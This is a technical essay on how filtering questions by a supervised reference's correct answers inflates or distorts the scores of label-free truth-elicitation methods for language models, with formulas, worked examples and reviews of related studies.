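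Truth is not always prominent when a model is familiar with a subject. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", because its training text so often mentions the two together. A supervised probe distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.69 when the errors relied on a strong association of this kind, compared with 0.93 when they did not. Errors based on an association made up 14% of answers about the most-viewed subjects and 1% of answers about the least-viewed. Something similar may happen with a popular misconception, where the model has seen the topic many times and strongly associates it with the wrong answer.

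These results suggest that the supervised reference and the label-free method tend to succeed on the same questions. If truth is the most prominent difference between the activations, the reference needs only a few labels to find it, and a label-free method can probably find it with none. If truth is a faint feature, the reference needs many more labels, and the label-free method will probably find a different feature. The filter therefore tends to keep questions on which the label-free method was already likely to do well.

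This argument is partly inferred. Haller and colleagues found that truth is easier to read on questions the model answers correctly, and Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free methods follow the most prominent feature. Neither study checked, question by question, whether truth was more prominent than competing features and whether the question would pass the filter. The strength of the link between the two should also depend on the reference. A prompt with four labelled examples can elicit only what is already prominent, whereas a probe trained on thousands of labels can find a faint feature, as it did in the reviews with Alice's opinion.

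### Questions on which experts and the public disagree

Popular beliefs are a likely candidate for what label-free elicitation might find instead of the truth. Whether the filter keeps a question about a popular belief depends largely on how much people have written about the correct answer.

The filter will usually keep a question about a famous misconception if the correction is widely published. For example, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, put 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The models judged the claim that screen use causes autism better than the people did, which the study attributes to the many published rebuttals. The belief about body language and liars probably belongs in the same group, since it appears in published lists of misconceptions.

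The filter is less likely to keep a question about a specialist finding that has had little coverage. The same questionnaire included the false claim that the repetitive behaviours of autistic people serve no purpose, and people did clearly better than the models on this item. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel suggest that much of the clinical literature describes autism in terms of deficits and that autistic people's own accounts are under-represented. A model trained on that literature may have had more examples of the mistaken view than of its correction. Its supervised reference could then easily give the wrong answer, and the filter would drop the question.

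The study offers useful examples but weak evidence. It gives no scores for the models on individual statements. Its figures for individual statements imply that the people were wrong about 24% of the time, but it reports 36.2% overall. Only about one person in seven agreed with each of these two claims, so the public was not mostly mistaken about them.

There are also questions the model cannot answer at all. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Brenda Johnston's birthplace. A model may know nothing about her and invent a city such as Portland. Her birthplace is an obscure fact, but a model could also lack the expert answer to a dispute between experts and the public if researchers settled it after the developer had collected the training data. If only the popular belief is in the training text, the model will almost always repeat it, and the filter will discard the question.

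| Kind of question | Example | What the training text probably contains | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous misconception | Screen use causes autism | The belief and many corrections | Usually kept |
| Specialist finding with little coverage | Repetitive behaviours serve no purpose | The belief and few corrections | Often discarded |
| Question the model can't answer | Where Brenda Johnston was born | Nothing that settles it | Discarded, apart from lucky guesses |

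The last two columns are inferences from the studies of familiarity, since nobody appears to have run the filter on questions sorted this way. An invented example shows how much the filter could change a test set. Suppose an evaluator collects 300 famous misconceptions, 500 specialist findings and 200 questions the model can't answer, and the filter keeps 90%, 40% and 10% of them, respectively. That leaves 270, 200 and 20 questions, so famous misconceptions rise from 30% of the set to 55%.

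The kept questions would then look much like TruthfulQA, where large models already do well without labels. Wen and colleagues found that internal coherence maximization matched training on correct labels on TruthfulQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but fell moderately short with an 8-billion-parameter one. We would expect this if truth becomes more prominent on famous misconceptions as models grow. Performance also depends on the prompt. Label-free methods did better on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla when Farquhar and colleagues added instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths.

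Frontier research questions differ from TruthfulQA in all three properties. They usually take more steps to answer. Few or no documents state the answer, and those that do may contradict one another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, noting that leading models increasingly agree on the standard answers to common questions, while the evidence on obscure facts is often spread over several documents that give different accounts. Where the research community still holds a mistaken view, that view is probably more prominent in the model than the truth.

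The filter causes only part of this difference. Test questions usually have published answers, so even an unfiltered set leans towards settled, well-documented questions. The filter then removes many of the questions about specialist findings that would have made the test set more like frontier research.

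## How far the filter shifts the score, and in which direction

The filter raises a label-free method's score if the method does better on the kept questions than on the discarded ones. Nobody appears to have published a label-free method's scores on the same question set with and without the filter, so we have to estimate the shift indirectly. We could calculate it exactly if we knew how often the method and the supervised reference both succeed on the same question. Without that, we can use published accuracies to bound the shift, and researchers have measured the effect of similar filters in other kinds of evaluation.

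### The formula for the shift

Pick a question at random from the original test set. Let S mean that the supervised reference answers it correctly, and U that the label-free method does. Then define:

- r = P(S), the retention rate
- F = P(U | S), the filtered score, which is the method's accuracy on the kept questions
- D = P(U | not S), its accuracy on the discarded questions
- A = P(U), the full score, which is its accuracy on all the questions

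The full score is the average of F and D, weighted by the number of questions behind each, so A = rF + (1 − r)D. Subtracting this from F gives

F − A = (1 − r)(F − D)

The filter shifts the score by the share of questions it discards, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between kept and discarded questions. In the earlier example, an evaluator kept 700 of 1,000 questions and reported 85%. If the method also answered 180 of the 300 discarded questions correctly, or 60%, its score on all 1,000 questions would be 77.5%. The filter would then have raised the score by 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 percentage points.

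We can also write the shift as a covariance:

F − A = Cov(U, S) / r

The covariance is P(U and S) − P(U)P(S), which is how much more often the two succeed together than they would if their successes were unrelated. In the example, both succeed on 59.5% of the questions. If their successes were unrelated, both would succeed on 0.775 × 0.7 = 54.25%. Dividing the 5.25-point difference by 0.7 gives 7.5 points, as before.

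Filtering therefore raises the score when the method and the reference tend to succeed on the same questions, and lowers it when one tends to succeed where the other fails. A rise is much more likely because both use the same model and do best on questions where truth is prominent in its activations.

Pan and Pan (2026) derived the same formula in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* for tests that count only the problems a model solved correctly. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the reason for the overlap. Statisticians call the general problem selection on an outcome. It also affects wage studies that include only people with jobs, because whether people take a job depends partly on what they could earn. Pan and Pan connect their filter to James Heckman's 1979 work on such samples.

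### A worked example

Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions in three groups, and that within each group, whether the reference succeeds on a question is independent of whether the label-free method does.

| Group | Questions | Supervised accuracy | Label-free accuracy | Kept by the filter | Kept and answered correctly by the label-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 95% | 93% | 475 | 442 |
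| Medium | 300 | 75% | 68% | 225 | 153 |
| Hard | 200 | 55% | 50% | 110 | 55 |
| All | 1,000 | 81% | 76.9% | 810 | 650 |

The filter raises the score by 3.3 points, from 76.9% on the full set to 80.2% (650 out of 810) on the filtered set, because it keeps nearly all the easy questions but only about half of the hard ones.

The method scores 50% on the hard questions alone. An evaluator who took 80.2% as a forecast for hard questions would overestimate the score by 30.2 points, but only 3.3 of those points come from the filter. The other 26.9 come from the test set, in which half of the questions are easy, and would remain if the filter were dropped.

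Assuming independence probably understates how much the filter raises the score. Two questions of equal difficulty can still differ in how familiar they are or how prominently the model represents the answer, and both the reference and the label-free method would do better on the more familiar or prominent one. Their correct answers overlap most if the label-free method never succeeds where the reference fails. In that case, all 769 of its correct answers are among the 810 kept questions, and the filtered score is 94.9%. The middle row of the next table is halfway between this case and independence.

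| Overlap within each group | Full score | Filtered score | Shift | Score on kept hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.9% | 80.2% | +3.3 | 50.0% |
| Halfway | 76.9% | 87.6% | +10.7 | 70.5% |
| Greatest possible | 76.9% | 94.9% | +18.0 | 90.9% |

The label-free method is equally accurate in all three rows and gets half of the hard questions right, which is no better than chance if these are yes-no questions. Yet in the middle row it scores 70.5% on the hard questions that pass the filter, which looks like evidence of elicited knowledge. This could happen if the model tends to answer "true" on questions it can't answer, and the reference and the method both inherit this tendency. Reporting filtered scores separately for easy and hard questions would not solve the problem, because the filter also selects within each group.

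### Shifts measured in other evaluations

Pan and Pan measured the effect of their filter on a test of whether a model's answers follow from the steps of a calculation. They gave each model an arithmetic problem, then the same problem with one intermediate value changed, and checked whether its second answer was correct for the changed problem. They compared the pass rate on all problems with the pass rate on problems whose original version the model had solved.

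GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original problems. It passed the test on 299 of these (58.1%) and on 208 of the other 485 (42.9%). Its pass rate over all the problems was 50.7%, so keeping only the solved problems raised it by 7.4 points. That increase equals the share of problems the filter removed (0.485) times the gap between the two groups' pass rates (15.2 points).

| Model | Problems | Retention rate | Pass rate, kept | Pass rate, discarded | Pass rate, all | Shift in points |
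|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 44.0% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 57.9% | 50.7% | 55.5% | +2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 50.7% | +7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 52.7% | +6.0 |

All four shifts are positive, though the two smaller ones could be due to chance. The two models with low retention rates had the largest shifts, partly because the filter discarded more of their questions.

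Pan and Pan also split GLM-5.3's shift by the number of operations in each problem. The filter's preference for problems with fewer operations accounted for 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 came from problems with the same number of operations, which corresponds to the overlap within groups in the worked example. Reweighting the kept problems to restore the original mix of operation counts removed only 23–34% of the shift. The number of operations is a crude measure of difficulty, so a better one might have explained more.

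At the same retention rate, the filter probably shifts the score more in label-free elicitation than in the arithmetic test. In the arithmetic test, the filter uses answers to one version of a problem and the score uses answers to another. In label-free elicitation, the reference and the method answer the same question, so whatever makes it easy for one is likely to help the other.

A similar filter can also lower a score. *QuestBench* (2025) tests whether a model asks for the missing piece of information in a problem that can't be solved without it. As a check, the study rescored each model on only the problems it had solved at least once when nothing was missing. With no examples in the prompt, scores on two sets of mathematics problems changed by between −8.3 and +39.0 points. The largest change was measured on only seven problems, so each was worth 14 points. In the four comparisons with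 more than 100 problems, the change was between −0.3 and +3.3 points. Several of these models were already close to a perfect score, so their scores had little room to rise.

### What published accuracies imply

To calculate a filtered score, we need to know which questions the reference and the label-free method each got right. Wen and colleagues report only averages over three runs, but these still limit what the filtered score could be. The table gives the accuracies they report for internal coherence maximization and contrast-consistent search, and the range of possible filtered scores for internal coherence maximization.

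| Dataset | Trained or prompted with labels | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search | Possible filtered score, internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 70.6–98.6% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% | 90.1–98.8% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported | 74.8–99.0% |
| Alpaca (helpful and harmless replies) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% | 51.1–100% |

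The labels are correct ones in the first three rows. For Alpaca, they are the judgements of single human annotators.

To see where the range for GSM8K comes from, imagine 1,000 test questions. The filter keeps 781 of them, and the label-free method answers 770 of the 1,000 correctly. In the lowest case, the method gets all 219 discarded questions right, which leaves 551 correct answers among the kept ones, or 70.6%. In the highest case, all 770 correct answers are among the kept questions, which gives 98.6%. In general,

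max(0, A + r − 1) / r ≤ F ≤ min(A, r) / r

If successes were independent, the filtered score would equal the full score of 77.0%. The filter could lower the GSM8K score by up to 6.4 points or raise it by up to 21.6.

Vision researchers have a measure that helps to narrow such a range. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares two observers by counting how often both are right or both are wrong, and then asks how far this exceeds the agreement we would expect by chance from their accuracies. The result, κ, is 0 for independent observers and 1 for observers who succeed and fail on exactly the same items. If c is the agreement expected by chance, it follows from the definitions that

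F − A = κ(1 − c) / (2r)

On GSM8K, c is 0.781 × 0.770 + 0.219 × 0.230, or about 0.65. The filtered score would be 82.6% if κ were 0.25 and 88.1% if κ were 0.5.

Nobody has reported κ for a supervised reference and a label-free method, but related evidence suggests that it is above zero. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with a method that uses the direction in which the activations vary most. In every setting, the two agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even separate models tend to make the same mistakes. Across 2,485 pairs of models on the benchmark collection HELM, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The filtered score on GSM8K is therefore very probably above 77.0%, though this evidence doesn't show by how much.

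The overlap can't be very large if the two accuracies are far apart, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out about κ. On TruthfulQA, contrast-consistent search scored 63.0% and the reference scored 92.0%. Even if all of the method's correct answers passed the filter, its score would rise only to 68.5%. The filter can multiply a score by at most 1/r, where r is the fraction of questions kept, so keeping 92% of the questions can't make a poor method look good.

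The ranges also depend on how well the evaluator trained the reference. Shrivastava and colleagues gained ten points from the full training set. If that gain brought the retention rate on GSM8K to 88.1% and the label-free accuracy stayed at 77.0%, the highest possible filtered score would drop from 98.6% to 87.4% because the filter would admit more questions.

The label-free accuracies themselves may be unreliable, because Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing them with the published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. They also suspect that some information about the correct answers leaked into the TruthfulQA results. The algorithm had access to which responses to a question shared the same correct label, so one obviously false response could reveal that several others were false too.

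A reader often has the opposite problem and knows the filtered score but not the full one. Since the method's accuracy on the discarded questions must lie between 0 and 100%,

rF ≤ A ≤ rF + 1 − r

The width of this range is the share of questions that the filter discarded. If the filtered score is 85%, the full score could be anywhere in these ranges:

| Retention rate | Lowest possible full score | Highest possible full score |
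|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 89.5% |
| 30% | 25.5% | 95.5% |

A filtered score without its retention rate therefore tells the reader almost nothing about accuracy on the original test set.

### Scores that understate success on known questions

So far the comparison has been with the full score. But an evaluator who uses the filter usually wants to know how often the method elicits an answer the model has, and the filtered score can underestimate this rate.

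Suppose a third of the kept questions are lucky guesses, which is what happens on true/false questions when the model knows half of the answers. The label-free method is right on 90% of the questions the model knows and on 50% of those it doesn't. Its filtered score is then

(2/3 × 90%) + (1/3 × 50%) = 76.7%

The filtered score of almost 77% understates how well the method elicits what the model knows, since the success rate on known questions is 13 points higher. The score also overstates accuracy on the full set by almost 7 points. That accuracy is 70% because only half of the original questions are known.

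An evaluator who knew that a third of the kept questions were lucky guesses by the reference could subtract the 16.7 points that guessing contributes to the filtered score and divide the rest by two thirds, which recovers the method's 90% score on known questions. This works only if the label-free method guesses independently of the reference. If it repeats all the reference's guesses, it gets every lucky guess right and every discarded question wrong. The score on all questions is still 70%, but the filtered score rises to 93.3%, and the correction gives an impossible 115%. The filtered score overstates success on known questions whenever the method is right on more than 90% of the questions the reference guessed correctly.

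### Successes that the filter removes

The supervised reference scores 100% on the kept questions by construction. No label-free method can beat it there, even one that scores higher on the full test set.

On Alpaca, Wen and colleagues' label-free method scored 68.0%, while the reference, the same model trained on labels from single human annotators, scored 65.5%. Both were scored against the majority judgement of four people. Out of 1,000 questions, the label-free method must have got at least 25 right that the reference got wrong. If their successes were independent, there would be about 235 such questions, and about 210 that only the reference got right. A filter that keeps only the questions the reference got right would remove all 235 and keep all 210. On the remaining questions, the reference would score 100% and the label-free method about 68%, so the label-free method would appear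 to trail by 32 points even though it leads by 2.5 on the full set.

A reference trained on error-free labels would presumably lose fewer of these comparisons. But researchers want label-free methods mainly for cases where human labels contain errors, and the filter removes the questions on which these methods could show an advantage.

On yes-no questions, a label-free method gets a kept question right only when it gives the same answer as the reference. The filtered score therefore measures agreement with the reference, and copying the reference's mistakes doesn't lower it because the filter discards those questions. This can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the filter keeps 70% of the questions. One method is right on 95% of the kept questions and 10% of the discarded ones, and another is right on 90% and 50%. The first scores 5 points higher after filtering, but on the full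 set it scores 69.5% and the second scores 78%.

Pan and Pan worked out when their filter would reverse the ranking of two models. In their simulations, reversals were common only when a model that relied on its written reasoning almost never reached the right answer without some other shortcut. Their simulated models differ from label-free methods in many ways, but the result suggests that reversals need a large difference on the discarded questions.

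Comparing models is also difficult because each model's supervised reference keeps a different set of questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test of social bias, usually scored as the share of stereotyped answers among the questions a model answers. The model was tested before and after training that changed only its response style. Of the questions that at least one version answered, both answered 86%. The score could therefore change because the retrained model answered different questions, even if its answers to the shared questions stayed the same.

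Using one model's filter for every model would give them all the same questions, but the set would still suit that model best. A property that a filter creates for one model may not hold for another. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal multiple-choice questions until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% of the rest from the options alone, without the question text. GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the selection, answered 51.5% of the same questions correctly under the same condition. Some of that difference must be due to GPT-5.6 being the stronger model.

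The filter also hides how confident a method is when the model can't know the answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer. A good method would give very high or very low truth scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the value judgements. They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be 50% if a method's scores were equally spread on both kinds of item. No label-free method reached 60%, even though some separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Testing only on the mathematics problems would have shown this separation but not the unwarranted confidence on value judgements.

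### Regression toward the mean

Some questions pass the filter because the reference happened to get them right. If the evaluator asks the selected questions again with different labelled examples in the prompt, the reference will get some wrong and score below 100%. This is regression toward the mean, in which results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time.

AI leaderboards have the same problem, because the top model's score is usually partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured this by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. A leaderboard with half as many tasks has about 1.4 times the bias, since luck averages out less over fewer tasks. The filter usually judges each question by a single answer, so luck has the largest effect there.

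In the worked example, suppose the reference has a 95% chance of answering any easy question correctly each time, a 75% chance for any medium one and a 55% chance for any hard one. A second run on the 810 kept questions would produce about 680 correct answers, or 84.0%. The label-free method scored 80.2% on those questions, which is 3.8 points lower. On the full test set, it is 4.1 points behind the reference. Comparing its 80.2% on the kept questions with the 100% the reference scored on them in its first run would give a gap of 19.8 points, about five times as large as the gap with the second run.

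This is an extreme case, because luck alone decides which questions within a group pass. If the reference always gave the same answers, its second score would be 100% and there would be no regression. Tang and Khanna's repeat test suggests that real models fall between these two cases. An evaluator who wants a ceiling for the kept questions should therefore use the reference's score from a fresh run.

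## What happens when the unlabelled training questions are filtered too

In the calculations so far, the label-free method's answers were fixed, and the filter only decided which ones to count. But the method learns from a pool of unlabelled questions, and an evaluator can filter that pool too, removing every question that the supervised reference got wrong. This can change the method's answers to the remaining questions, because most label-free methods use the whole pool to decide how to answer each one.

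Contrast-consistent search subtracts averages over the whole pool and fits one probe to everything in it. Bootstrapped prompting uses the model's answers to some questions as examples for others. Internal coherence maximization chooses all the labels together. Unlike these methods, a bare prompt presents one question at a time, so the answer doesn't depend on the rest of the pool.

Let A and F be the full and filtered scores of a method that learned from the full pool, as before. Let F* be its score on the kept test questions after it has learned from a filtered pool. Then

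F* − A = (F* − F) + (F − A)

F − A is the change from scoring fewer test questions, and F* − F is the effect of filtering the training pool. An evaluator who filters both the pool and the test set reports F*, and needs a second run that trains on the full pool to separate the two effects. Nobody appears to have published both runs for a label-free method.

Qiu and colleagues note that people typically use these methods to label a given set of questions and then measure accuracy on that same set, so the pool is also the test set. When the two are the same, discarding questions before running the method filters both, while discarding them afterwards filters only the test set.

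### How one question affects the answer to another

Internal coherence maximization shows the dependence most clearly, because its scoring rule covers the whole pool. Wen and colleagues give a set of labelled questions D the score

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled questions) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ its proposed label. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both labelled "true". The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many new labels. Without the penalty for contradictions, the algorithm can score well by giving every item the same label. It almost always did so on Alpaca, but rarely on TruthfulQA.

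The scoring rule doesn't use correct answers. A labelling scores well if it follows a pattern that the model can easily continue, and the highest-scoring pattern for the whole pool may be the wrong one for some of its questions.

Qiu and colleagues give an example of how joint labelling changes an answer. A model assigns a probability of 30% to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. It divides the other 70% equally among four combinations, in which the burger gets mustard or some other sauce and the fries get ketchup or some other sauce. If the only question is about burgers, mustard beats mayonnaise by 35% to 30%. If the questions about burgers and fries are answered together, the most probable pair is mayonnaise for both, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the other pairs, so the answer about burgers changes to mayonnaise.

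The same thing can happen with a popular belief. In an invented example, a pool contains four statements on which popular belief is wrong, including the one about liars, and the model has learned the expert view of all four. Some are true and some are false. No two contradict each other, so the penalty is zero.

If the other labels in the pool follow expert opinion, the model gives the expert label of a known statement a probability of 0.9. If they follow popular belief, it gives the popular label a probability of only 0.7, because it has also learned the research. The log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42 for the expert labels and 4 × ln 0.7 = −1.43 for the popular ones, so the method selects the expert labels.

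We can now add statements about research that is missing from the training text, although the popular belief is there. If the other labels follow expert opinion, the model can only guess, giving each label a probability of 0.5. If they follow popular belief, the popular label has a probability of 0.9. Each added statement therefore lowers the log-probability of the expert labelling by 0.69 and that of the popular labelling by only 0.11.

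| Pool | Sum, expert labelling | Sum, popular labelling | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 known statements | −0.42 | −1.43 | Expert |
| 4 known, 1 unknown | −1.11 | −1.53 | Expert |
| 4 known, 2 unknown | −1.81 | −1.64 | Popular |
| 4 known, 3 unknown | −2.50 | −1.74 | Popular |

Multiplying by α doesn't change which labelling scores highest. Adding two unknown statements to the pool switches the labels of all four known statements from right to wrong, even though the model knows as much about them as before. An evaluator who filters only the test set would report 0% accuracy on the four known statements, but would report 100% if they also removed the two unknown statements from the pool.

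A real filter would not remove every unknown statement. If the reference guesses on four of them, about two will pass, which is enough for the popular labelling to get the highest score. A real model would also move more gradually between the two patterns, and the search doesn't always find the labelling with the highest score. The effect can also reverse, since adding statements the model knows well would increase the expert labels' lead.

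Qiu and colleagues address the objection that label-free elicitation could settle on any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the model's training text contradicts most coherent falsehoods, which therefore score poorly from the start, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth. The reply is convincing for famous misconceptions with many published corrections, but much weaker for specialist findings with little coverage. Qiu and colleagues also warn that accuracy can suffer badly when the unlabelled questions concentrate on a niche that the model's training data barely covers, which is likely for frontier research questions.

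### Removing wrongly labelled questions from the pool

The closest measurement of a filtered pool comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. In the label-free version, the model answers each question several times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on mathematics problems in three ways. One run rewarded correct answers, one rewarded majority answers, and one rewarded majority answers but left out every problem where the majority was wrong.

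Training on all the majority answers improved performance at first, then made it fall rapidly. Before the sharp decline, the majority answers had become steadily less accurate, so each round of training reinforced more errors. Performance remained stable when the researchers left out the problems with wrong majority answers, but they needed the correct answers to identify those problems.

This run resembles training on a filtered pool but is more favourable to the method. It removed the questions that the label-free majority got wrong, so every remaining training label was correct. The filter instead removes the questions that the supervised reference gets wrong, which would leave some wrong majority answers in the pool. Training on that pool would probably be more stable than training on the full pool, but less stable than in this run.

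The same study tried giving the model correct answers to 20% of the problems and majority answers to the rest. For several ways of choosing the 20%, dropping the other 80% gave better results than keeping it. A larger pool can therefore be worse than a much smaller one if many of its labels are wrong.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) attributes the collapse to the way rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement amplify the preferences it already has. These rewards help when the model's initial confidence matches correctness, but lead to collapse when training goes beyond what the model knows. Every such method the study tested eventually failed, whatever its settings. Filtering unknown questions out of the pool removes much of what causes the failure, so a test on the filtered pool may not reveal it.

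### Filtering the pool without correct answers

Without trustworthy labels for the target questions, a developer can't filter them with a supervised reference, but could still select those on which the model is confident. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) keeps an unlabelled question if all the model's answers to it agree, and postpones highly uncertain ones to later rounds. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only if it is far more common than the alternatives. It argues that on hard questions correct answers are rare and wrong ones varied, so the most common answer may have few votes and be wrong.

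Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested a rule of this kind with bootstrapped prompting. From 512 examples, they used only the 64 "true" and 64 "false" answers in which the model was most confident as examples for the next round. The most confident quarter of the model's first answers was much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more so on grade-school mathematics and Alpaca. So the rule helped on TruthfulQA after one round and made little difference on the other two datasets. After more rounds, it was not much better than choosing examples at random.

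Confidence can't identify a question on which the model is confidently wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show why collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is correct with probability ρ. If ρ is below 0.5, the probability that the majority of m attempts is wrong is at least

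1 − e^(−2m(0.5 − ρ)²)

With ρ = 0.3, one attempt is wrong 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% of the time, and a majority of 33 at least 93% of the time. More votes make the outcome more stable because the majority more often matches the model's usual answer, which is wrong here. Without outside information, a developer can't tell this decisive majority from a correct one.

The two kinds of filter therefore treat a popular misconception in opposite ways. If the model answers "yes" to the question about liars in every attempt, and the supervised reference does too, a filter with correct labels removes the question. A confidence filter keeps it, and the model then trains on the wrong answer. An evaluator who filters the pool with correct labels tests the method under conditions that a developer can't reproduce when the target questions are unlabelled.

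### Standard datasets and idealized conditions

Even without a filter, the usual datasets are unlikely to contain many questions that would mislead the method. Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple techniques worked almost as well as training on correct labels for several of these datasets. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy was about 61% using prompts with random labels and about 68% using prompts with correct labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed most of this gap. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own answers to bare prompts, after correcting any contradictions between them. This worked almost as well as fine-tuning on a similar number of correct labels for mathematics and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

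The larger, full training sets raised the supervised ceiling but mostly did not improve the label-free techniques. Some of these techniques fell to 50–55% accuracy after one or two passes through the data when the model kept generating new labels during training. Using one fixed set of labels prevented this collapse, but bootstrapping still did not benefit from the extra questions.

The suspected leak between responses in TruthfulQA also depends on which responses are in the pool. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government, and the dataset lists several responses that contradict one another but have the same correct label. The algorithm must label them all true or all false. Since they can't all be true, labelling them all false is more consistent, even if the model doesn't know the right city. Removing all but one of these responses would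 remove that clue, so filtering a pool can also make a label-free method less accurate, at least on datasets built this way.

Shrivastava and colleagues call their test conditions "idealized". The training sets contain roughly equal numbers of true and false items, no common feature is more salient than truth, and every item has an objective answer. Filtering nearly guarantees objective answers, since a question without a correct answer can't pass. It also makes a common feature more salient than truth less likely, because the supervised reference tends to fail where another feature hides the truth.

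But filtering can undermine the first condition. Suppose a pool contains 500 true and 500 false statements, and the model knows 20% of each. If the reference answers "true" for every statement the model doesn't know, the filter keeps all 500 true statements but only the 100 false ones the model knows, so 83% of the filtered pool is true.

### Pools with distracting features or unequal labels

Canavan and colleagues built datasets that break each of the three conditions. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. The label-free methods they tested were bootstrapped prompting, contrast-consistent search and a probe that follows the direction in which the activations vary most. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy labelled questions (here, comparing the sizes of numbers) in the hope that the result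 holds on harder ones. Finally, they combined the two approaches and built ensembles that averaged the scores of many probes.

The first set of experiments added features that compete with truth. For each mathematics problem, the model had to say which of two solutions was correct. When the prompt mentioned a professor's answer, which agreed with one of the two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense of a random solution changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it was the most salient feature, consistent with what Farquhar and colleagues had found for contrast-consistent search.

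In the other half of the experiment on political statements described at the start, the prompt asked for a statement's political stance, and every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as intended. Most methods therefore followed political stance whether the prompt asked for stance or for factual correctness. Only ensembles built from the directions in which the activations vary most followed the prompt in both cases. But these ensembles failed on comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

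Another set of experiments varied the share of correct items in the pool. With only correct solutions to mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search and the probe based on variation did much worse than with a balanced pool. With only incorrect solutions, they surprisingly did as well as with a balanced pool, or better. If every solution is wrong, statements that a solution is true are always false, and statements that it is false are always true. Subtracting each group's average should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference in wording.

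The results were worse on a security task, where the methods had to rank malicious command sequences as more suspicious than safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the sequences in the pool were safe, no method that learned from the pool exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Easy-to-hard generalization reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. This method doesn't use the pool, so imbalance or filtering in the pool doesn't affect it.

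These experiments show that the contents of the pool can change a method's performance considerably, but they don't measure the effect of the filter, because Canavan and colleagues changed the features and the label balance rather than removing questions that a supervised reference got wrong. Their results may also overstate how well the probes perform. They chose the layer on which contrast-consistent search worked best with unmodified mathematics problems, and for fully unsupervised probes they used correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant true.

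### Confidence on questions without an answer

To break the third condition, Canavan and colleagues used the mixture described earlier of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They ran this test on the 70-billion-parameter model. Their measure, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the mathematics, is called relative confidence. Let G be the scores of the mathematics solutions and P those of the political claims. Then

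relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

The denominator is the variance of all the scores when both kinds of item have equal weight. Some invented scores show how the measure behaves:

| Scores of mathematics solutions | Scores of political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +4, half −4 | All 0 | 100% |
| Half +4, half −4 | Half +4, half −4 | 50% |
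| Half +4, half +2 | Half −2, half −4 | 5% |

The first row is the ideal result. In the second row, the method is as confident about politics as about mathematics. In the third, it has mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart.

Both the easy-to-hard and the label-free methods stayed below 60%. If political claims and mathematics solutions have the same average score, a value below 60% means that the standard deviation of scores is at least 82% as large for the political claims as for the mathematics solutions. If the averages differ, the value is low partly because the scores separate the two subjects.

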